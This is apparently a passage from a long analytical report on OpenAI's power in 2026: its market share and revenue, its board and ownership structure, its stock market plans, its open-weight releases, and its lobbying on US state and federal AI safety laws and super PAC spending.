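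Altman can reply that he never meant the labs' rules to be final. The 2023 plan treated voluntary rules as a first step towards binding ones. Legislation is slow, the American government has been hostile to global action, and models are improving quickly. If the labs do nothing until Congress acts, voters may get their say only after an accident. On this view, labs should restrain themselves now, and legislators should replace their rules later.

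This is a good defence of rules that only restrict labs. If OpenAI delays a model because its safety case is weak, the public loses no say, since a legislature can still permit or forbid the model later. But a capability threshold also lets labs go ahead once they agree that the safeguards are sufficient, and everyone else then has to live with a more capable AI that may be impossible to withdraw. By Altman's own standard, someone outside the labs must be able to refuse permission for that step. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they gave no institution the power to refuse on society's behalf.

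## How much power does OpenAI itself hold?

As long as nobody outside the labs can refuse OpenAI permission to build a more capable model, the main limits on the company are competition and its own governance. Ten days before Altman's April post, OpenAI (2026) announced that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT every week and that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. By 2 November ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, which researches private companies and took the figure from OpenAI's Adam Fry. That is about one in seven people alive. Google said in February that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, a looser measure because it includes people who open the app only once a month.

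OpenAI's valuation has also grown, though by less than the company wanted. In September it hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). On 6 November it reportedly received $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, with up to $9 billion more to come (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic was aiming for a $1.5 trillion valuation in its stock market listing, but one of its shareholders reportedly suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion.

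OpenAI needs the money because it has promised to spend far more than it earns. By July it had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, over 13 times its annualized revenue in the autumn. In June, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (2026) described the company as burning $2.20 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI is a big enough customer to influence which chips and data centers other companies build, but it depends on investors who could lose patience. Google is less exposed to that risk because it can pay for much of its AI with advertising revenue.

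### Does OpenAI earn more than Anthropic?

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a whole year. At the time of the April post, the latest reported figures were $25 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's figure was from the end of February, according to The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*, so it was slightly out of date.

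OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud providers differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through such a provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

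In the April memo in which Dresser accused Anthropic of elitism, she told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic was inflating its figure by $8 billion. Platformer pointed out that an anonymous source had told Semafor that $8 billion was instead the amount OpenAI would add to its own figure by counting the way Anthropic does. Either adjustment puts OpenAI $3 billion ahead, at $25 billion to $22 billion if Anthropic's figure is lowered, or $33 billion to $30 billion if OpenAI's is raised. Nobody outside the companies could check the $8 billion estimate.

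By autumn, a similar adjustment no longer put OpenAI ahead. Journalists reported in September that its annualized revenue was $70 billion, a figure OpenAI had prepared for investors who wanted to compare it directly with Anthropic. OpenAI's usual method gave $50 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by November, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

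| Annualized revenue | OpenAI, its own method | OpenAI, Anthropic's method | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reports in April 2026 | $25 billion | $33 billion, if the $8 billion estimate is right | $30 billion |
| Latest reports in autumn 2026 | $50 billion | $70 billion | $81 billion |

The autumn figures are from different months, and Anthropic was growing so fast that a few weeks make a difference. Still, OpenAI is clearly not pulling far ahead of its closest rival. The gap between these two labs and most other AI companies may matter more for the concentration of power. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculated that the two labs' combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and late August.

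### ChatGPT at home, Claude at work

OpenAI's lead is largest among consumers. The company said in March that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. Competition for business customers is much closer. Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. The Decoder reported that in April 2026, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. Anthropic's figure had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for investors, calls enterprise the market "that OpenAI is losing" in one of its headings.

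Ramp's customers are mostly American, and its index counts whether a firm pays a lab, not how much it pays. A firm can pay both labs, so the percentages are not market shares. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both, twice as many as a year earlier. They may be using each lab for different work, or trying both before choosing one.

Chinese developers compete mainly on price. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reported that cost-conscious customers were turning to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of business customers at either American lab. Payment data can understate the use of Chinese models, because firms can run open weights on their own servers without paying the developer, or use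 them through an American hosting company. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* noted that hosts offering cheap open-source models were among the fastest-growing sellers on its platform.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

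HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three companies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. It is close to zero when a market has many tiny firms, and 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one company with half the market adds ten times as much to the index as ten companies with 5% each.

For AI, the index depends heavily on which market one chooses. OpenAI's own figures make it possible to calculate it for time spent in AI apps. The company said in March that people spent four times as much time in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which gives ChatGPT an 80% share and contributes 6,400 points. The other 20% adds almost nothing if many small apps split it and 400 points if a single app has all of it, so the index lies between 6,400 and 6,800.

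Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800, and they presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. Combining two companies with percentage shares a and b raises it by 2ab, so if ChatGPT had 80% of the market and OpenAI bought an app with 1%, the index would rise by 160 points. The guidelines are for judging mergers, though, and a company can legally become this large by attracting users.

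The 80% figure has some weaknesses. OpenAI published it in a funding announcement without naming the source of the data or the apps it counted. The company also said that ChatGPT had four times the usage of the next largest app. If both figures were exact, nothing would be left for any third app. AI answers inside a search engine or an office program probably don't count as time in an AI app. The figure also dates from March, and *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) described a July report by the web analytics firm Similarweb on a market that was both growing and fragmenting.

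The conclusion would hold even if ChatGPT's share were well below 80%, because a company with more than about 42% of a market puts the index above 1,800 however the others divide the rest. ChatGPT would have had to lose almost half its share of people's time since March for this market's index to fall below 1,800.

OpenAI's power over its users is still limited, because many of them could open a rival's app tomorrow. Ramp's economists considered it very easy to switch between coding models. A high index is more worrying when customers can't easily leave, and the memory features and connected apps OpenAI is developing will probably make leaving ChatGPT harder.

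### Suppliers and owners in common

The labs are also less independent of one another than their market shares suggest. OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and its competitor Google, and runs most of its models on Nvidia's chips. In April CoreWeave agreed to provide capacity to Anthropic as well. A shortage at one chipmaker or a decision by one cloud provider could therefore affect several labs, even if the chatbot market were perfectly competitive.

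Some suppliers are also investors. In OpenAI's March round, Nvidia invested $30 billion and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also have billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Amazon gains if either lab does well, so it has less reason than an investor in only one of them to want that lab to take customers from the other. Being both supplier and investor gives Amazon and Nvidia a kind of power over AI that chatbot user counts don't measure.

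The index also measures current customers, while the power Altman worries about comes from building the most capable future model. That depends on compute, so a lab with few consumers but enough chips could still reach superintelligence first, but a popular app with no chips of its own could not. The index also leaves out influence over what people read and believe. When OpenAI changes how ChatGPT answers political questions, it changes the answers for more than a billion people, which is close to the danger Altman warned about in September.

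### Who controls OpenAI?

Ownership and control are separate at OpenAI. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. When the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of it, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

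Both stakes have probably shrunk since then. New shares worth $122 billion would make up about 14% of a company worth $852 billion. If OpenAI issued all of them, a shareholder who bought none would fall from 27% to about 23%, or from 26% to about 22%. Microsoft's stake is probably between 23% and 27%, because it took part in the round and much of Amazon's money is conditional. OpenAI also sold more than $3 billion of the shares, about 2.5% of the round, to individuals through banks, and presented this as a way to broaden ownership.

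Microsoft's hold over OpenAI has loosened in other ways. On 27 April, the day after Altman published the April principles, the two companies changed their contract. Hiner reported in *Altman reframes who controls AI’s future* that OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Microsoft's Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft is still a very large shareholder and supplier, with a contract to sell OpenAI a further $250 billion of cloud services, but it cannot choose OpenAI's directors.

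The Foundation is formally in charge, but to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule themselves. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. Directors will seldom use their seats on the charity's board to veto a product they have already approved on the company's board.

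The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, are a more independent check. They enforce the law on charities and can go to court if a charity's directors abandon its purpose or misuse its assets. The Statesman's *Explained* noted that the restructuring took nearly a year to negotiate and that officials in both states reviewed it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on the condition that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The safety committee may halt the release even of a model that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify her before significantly changing its governance.

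The two attorneys general are elected, so they are the closest thing to the democratic control Altman wants. But only voters in two American states elect them, and their job is to protect a charity's mission, not to decide how capable AI should become. They also can't act on a breach until they discover it. Ordinary users have even less recourse, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

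Altman has little formal power beyond his job and his board seats, and he received no shares in the restructuring. His real power comes from the willingness of staff and investors to follow him. During his brief dismissal in 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. A corporate charter cannot easily limit this kind of power, but Altman could lose it if staff and investors lost confidence in him.

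### Going public

A stock market listing would also give public shareholders a claim on the company. OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork. It had not decided when to list, and said that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). Altman described the company's next phase at the time as one of "broad distribution of power", the AP's O'Brien (2026) reported. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By November the plan was to list in 2027.

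Hiner, who welcomed the April principles, worried that once the labs were public, "all of the financial incentives will favor centralization." Shareholders generally want a company to win as much of its market as it can. The Foundation could resist them, since new investors would not get its power to appoint directors. But those directors, and employees who own shares, would see the share price fall each time the board put safety or wider access ahead of growth. Outsiders would benefit from a listing because OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts, and they could stop guessing at its revenue.

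### What OpenAI gives away

OpenAI gives the public wide access to its models but releases the weights of only a few. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone may download and modify them and sell products based on them, and the smaller one runs on a good laptop. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable model, and kept its weights closed. In October 2025 it added gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the two open models that sort content according to rules the user writes.

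OpenAI's most capable models, up to and including GPT-6 Astra, are closed. People can use them through OpenAI or its partners, on terms OpenAI sets and can change. OpenAI did not publish the training data even for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so others can adapt those models but not rebuild them from scratch.

There are good reasons to hold back the strongest models. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-6 Cyber, which the company launched on 5 November, to develop 948 exploits for Linux and find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, criminals could have removed any restrictions the company had trained into it and searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

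Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, has suggested a compromise in which a model somewhat behind the best ones serves as a "common working space" for the whole industry, as Hiner quoted him. The gpt-oss models served this purpose when they came out, but an open model has to keep improving as the best models do to stay useful. Otherwise developers will turn to DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies, and much of the sharing that limits OpenAI's power will come from its competitors.

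### Is OpenAI buying compute for everyone's benefit?

In the April principles, Altman anticipates the complaint that OpenAI's spending contradicts its talk of decentralized power. He admits that it looks weird to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small," building data centers around the world, and making more of the technology in-house. He says a belief in universal prosperity drives all of this. He argues that people will create more wealth and discover more science if everyone has easy-to-use AI with a lot of compute behind it, and that this requires far more infrastructure at a much lower cost.

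The Decoder objected that the principles serve to justify business decisions OpenAI has already made. What the company told investors less than four weeks earlier is good evidence for this. It called durable access to compute "the strategic advantage that compounds across the entire system" and described a flywheel in which more compute produces better models, which make better products, which bring in more users and money to pay for more compute. If the flywheel works as OpenAI says, a lead in compute tends to grow. That is a good reason to invest in OpenAI, but it could also concentrate power over AI.

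The best reply is that the same purchase can serve both purposes. In March ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, so only about one in 18 paid. The rest also use compute, and they would be the first to face tighter limits or worse models if OpenAI had less of it. OpenAI also told investors that compute "expands access", so Altman did not invent this justification for the public. And if OpenAI had bought less, Google might have had a bigger lead, which would have done little to spread power.

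This reply is convincing about the need for compute but not about who should control it. Chip supply is limited in the short run, so a huge order from OpenAI leaves fewer chips for universities and smaller labs and raises the price they pay. Over several years, such orders encourage suppliers to build more factories, which should make compute cheaper for everyone. Which effect is larger also depends on how OpenAI uses its capacity. Using chips to serve free users widens access immediately, while using them to train the next model strengthens OpenAI first. Altman could support his defence by publishing how OpenAI divides its compute between these uses, but the principles include no such figures.

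## Has OpenAI supported laws that would limit it?

OpenAI has supported some laws that would limit it, and has supported more since spring 2026. Most of these would require AI labs to disclose their safety plans, report accidents or hire auditors. OpenAI has been much less willing to accept laws that would let officials stop a release or make the company pay for a disaster, although Altman once asked Congress to license powerful AI.

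### Altman's two Senate hearings

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw the licence of a lab that broke its safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by independent experts. Under such a law, OpenAI would have needed a government licence for its main business.

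On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He asked for a single, light federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

The two positions are not exact opposites, since a regulator could license a developer without approving each of its models. But an agency that can withdraw a licence can also stop a release, and in 2025 Altman no longer asked for such an agency. He may have changed his mind because DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese developers were. Each view also suited the senators who ran the hearing where he gave it.

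### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must manage risks, keep detailed records and make human oversight possible. In a 2022 document, OpenAI told European officials that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine published the document in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. In May he had also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he took this back within days.

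OpenAI had a point, because the same model can be used to write a poem or to reject a job applicant, and only the second use needs close supervision. But a rule that covers only how models are used leaves a small firm that uses one responsible for flaws that only the developer can find and fix.

Legislators settled on separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

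Platformer considers OpenAI's lobbying in Europe an attempt to weaken the EU's AI Act. OpenAI did get lighter rules for general-purpose models than the Act's high-risk category would have imposed, but it accepted the result. In 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements for these models, while Meta refused to sign.

### California's SB 1047

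California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune, according to The Verge Today. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply. The bill was milder than the licensing Altman had proposed, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and would not have needed permission.

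OpenAI opposed the California bill in August 2024. It argued in a letter to legislators that the bill would hamper the industry's growth and America's global leadership, while Anthropic ended up backing it, The Verge Today reported. OpenAI also argued that Congress should handle risks to national security. This is consistent with Altman's testimony, in which he asked for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to creating one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no binding rules rather than imperfect ones.

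Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The bill's main author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the labs now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

In the same session, OpenAI supported AB 3211, a bill on watermarking AI-generated content, as ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reported. The bill never reached Newsom. Labels on images would have been useful to the public but would not have limited how capable OpenAI could make its models.

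### SB 53 and the subpoena

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. In a California State Senate press release, his office described the bill as writing the labs' existing voluntary commitments into law. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse it, according to Terms.Law (2026).

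OpenAI asked for another way to comply. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). PYMNTS quoted his request that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code is demanding, but a federal agreement could have been much weaker, depending on what the two sides negotiated. Either way, California would have handed enforcement of its law to someone else.

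Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September without that general exemption, although the law lets the state accept comparable federal incident-reporting rules. OpenAI welcomed the law as a step towards harmony with federal policy.

While the bill was pending, a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode. Encode supported SB 53 and had also filed a brief on Musk's side in his lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. Calvin denied this and said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about SB 53.

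OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, because a litigant may investigate who is helping the other side. It had much less reason to ask for an advocate's messages about a safety bill. Even if nobody at OpenAI meant to intimidate Calvin, other small groups would have learned that opposing the company could lead to legal bills and a visit from a deputy.

### From a liability shield to audits in Illinois

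When Altman published the April post, OpenAI was backing Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

The word "recklessly" sets a higher standard than negligence, because a reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one only fails to take reasonable care. Under SB 3444, victims of a disaster could have proved that OpenAI was negligent and still received nothing from it. Ordinary negligence law requires only reasonable care, so it already accounts for a possible defense of the bill, that no developer can foresee every crime people will commit with a general-purpose tool.

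Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's preferred bill was unlikely to pass.

OpenAI stopped supporting SB 3444 within weeks, after its employees complained, and endorsed the much stronger SB 315 (Transformer, *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July. It made Illinois the third state with a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and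 an anonymous channel for employees to report problems.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI will support a law that constrains it, though the constraint is modest. Auditors check whether a developer complies with the law, but the law largely lets each lab write its own safety framework, so a lab with a lax framework could pass. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $50 billion in the autumn, or about $3 million every half hour. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity from a failed audit than about the fine.

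### One national standard

OpenAI's position has developed most on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). States were then considering more than 781 AI bills. The country had almost no federal AI law, so preemption then would have replaced many possible rules with hardly any. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

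With Congress stuck, Lehane began to promote what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together amount to a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), he argued that a patchwork of laws takes engineers' time away from safety work, especially at small companies, and that states lack the experts and the access to classified information needed to judge threats to national security.

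His point about expertise is strong, since few state officials could tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. His point about small companies is weaker, because the main duties in California's law apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies of that size can afford to comply with several similar laws.

Terms.Law contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's practice of supporting a stronger law in each successive state. In Massachusetts, for example, Anthropic backed a requirement that independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks. Lehane warned against such "policy creep". Matching laws are easier to follow, but if every state must copy the previous state's law, none can tighten its rules when models become more dangerous.

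OpenAI published a federal plan on 2 June 2026. It would build on the state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. States would lose the power to regulate the same safety risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasted OpenAI's plan with a rival framework under which the government could block or reverse a release.

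The blueprint is a better offer than the one OpenAI made in 2025 because it includes mandatory testing and duties for the labs. But if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release, it could only recommend changes. Although Lehane wrote that critical decisions should be "made by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs", the lab would still make the most critical decision, which is whether to release the model.

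Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also released a draft federal bill. It would freeze for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but leave laws on their use alone, according to Nolan's *Congress Finally Wrote the Preemption Down*. Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" without endorsing all of it.

Meanwhile OpenAI kept supporting state bills. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that in September the company endorsed four bills awaiting Newsom's decision, on independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's safety and biological threats. Nair suspected a plan to shut out competitors, because OpenAI wanted federal rules to cover only the top labs and to exempt startups and open-weight models. But the exemption would help startups compete by sparing them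 the cost of complying. The rules would favour large companies only once a rival grew big enough to lose the exemption.

OpenAI declared strong support for the children's bill in a public letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that Altman also tried to speak to the governor about the bill shortly before it passed. Voters can't compare a private call with the final law as they can a public letter.

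### Company money and personal money

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The 2024 total was still modest compared with Meta's, which was about $24 million. OpenAI's federal figures also exclude its lobbying in state capitals, where it has done much of its recent work.

Far more money has gone into elections, but it came from individuals. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants a single federal framework that would override stronger state laws. The table lists OpenAI's money separately from that of its president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

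| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal lobbying in 2024 | $1.76 million |
| OpenAI | Super PACs and candidates, up to June 2026 | Nothing, by its own account |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $25 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million |

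The Brockmans therefore supplied about a third of Leading the Future's money, and that gift alone was 14 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2024. Particle.news reported their gifts to both groups in *OpenAI Distances Itself From Cofounder's Political Donations*. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI called Brockman's support for Leading the Future personal and said no outside political group spoke for the company.

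Transformer found reasons to doubt that OpenAI and Leading the Future are fully separate. Lehane was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliate Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his four funders and wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had funded the network, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have meant Brockman's money when he named OpenAI. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check.

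Brockman and his wife never made the second $25 million donation that Leading the Future had announced, and he told staff in June that he had no plans to give more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman drops his second $25m gift* (2026) reported that employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Some employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

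Leading the Future had spent $37.6 million on 50 races by the end of the November elections, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that the writer Molly White runs. It spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, a competing network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

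The network's spending achieved little in November. Its largest outlay in a competitive race was more than $5 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. AI super PACs on both sides had largely avoided such races. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, though he may have been objecting to the tactics rather than the principle.

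A super PAC can influence legislators even when it loses elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argued that the crypto industry's similar groups get much of their leverage in Congress from legislators' fear of them. A legislator who saw $8.2 million spent on attacks against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that effect would not show up in election results. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors. That total includes donations from supporters of stricter rules, so the problem it describes, a few rich donors having far more influence than voters, is not limited to OpenAI's allies.

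### When does lobbying become a way to escape control?

Casey Newton, Platformer's columnist, wrote days after the April post that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn" when they tried to regulate AI. He saw the Illinois liability bill as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability". Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which backed the competing bill, but the cases Newton cites are real. "At every turn" was already too strong in April, because OpenAI had supported watermarking and Altman had asked for licensing. The phrase has become less accurate since then because OpenAI has supported SB 315.

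Lobbying is part of the democratic process, and legislators can refuse what a company wants. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 was ordinary lobbying, however weak its arguments. A company starts to escape control when it hides who is speaking, makes it burdensome for critics to oppose it, or wins a law that takes decisions away from voters and courts without putting another effective check in their place.

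By that standard, the subpoena is troubling because of its probable effect on critics. SB 3444 would have gone further by stopping courts from holding a careless developer responsible. Preemption is harder to judge. One elected legislature replaces others if Congress passes strong rules before overriding the states, but companies are left to decide for themselves if it overrides the states first, as OpenAI's 2025 request would have allowed.

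The evidence is clearest on concealment, but it points to Build American AI, not OpenAI. The group admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts that posed as independent people. OpenAI had condemned such tactics days earlier.

In October, Kate Aronoff of The New Republic argued in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026) that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies. The April post fits her description well. Altman wrote about his family, his regrets and his fear of concentrated power, and readers debated whether he meant it, while his company was backing a bill to shield itself from lawsuits.

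But people who want regulation can also use an executive's words. After OpenAI disowned Leading the Future in June, Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher there, pointed out that he and his colleagues could now show the company's statement to congressional staff.

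## Does giving everyone access to AI keep power spread out?

In his April post, Altman responded to the contest over AGI by proposing to share the technology so widely that nobody could control it alone. Whether that would work depends on what is shared. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that labs mean by the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it (governance).

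| What spreads | Example | What can stay in a few hands |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Anyone can open ChatGPT | The power to set its rules and its price |
| Development | More than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages | The compute to build a stronger one |
| Profits | A lab promises to donate part of any enormous profits | Every decision about its models |
| Governance | A citizens' assembly chosen by lot decides whether a lab may release a model | Use, if the assembly votes to restrict it |

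Success in one row of the table may not change the others. The donation row refers to the Windfall Clause, a proposal that labs bind themselves to give away part of their profits above a threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold would now be more than $1 trillion a year, many times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that reached it could make millions of poor people richer without giving them any say over AI.

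Sometimes it may be better to limit who can use an AI system. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running it, and someone could use it to find new toxins. If a small group ran the tool and everyone could get the medicines, the benefits would spread without the danger.

For this reason they rank governance above the other three. Wide access is one of the things a public might choose, so a company that calls its free app "democratization" is assuming the public would choose it. They suggest the company say "broad accessibility" instead. They are right about the wording, but a majority can be wrong to deny people a useful tool. They count constitutional protections for minorities among democratic methods, which partly addresses that concern.

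*Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites Luchs for the harsher criticism that even schemes for public participation give people little chance to contest the AI industry's power structures. OpenAI's survey about the Model Spec fits that description, since it covered only how the company's models answer.

### What people can do with access

Altman used to worry that AI would concentrate influence in a few corporations. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson he now saw things differently because so many people had adopted AI. OpenAI's June 2026 plan compares AI with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. As access spread, people no longer had to haul water or end their day at sunset, though OpenAI acknowledges that the benefits came unevenly.

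Electricity shows that access can improve lives, but it does less to show that access spreads power. A farmer with electric light had no more say over the power company than before. Many rural Americans got a say only when they formed cooperatives and owned the lines themselves.

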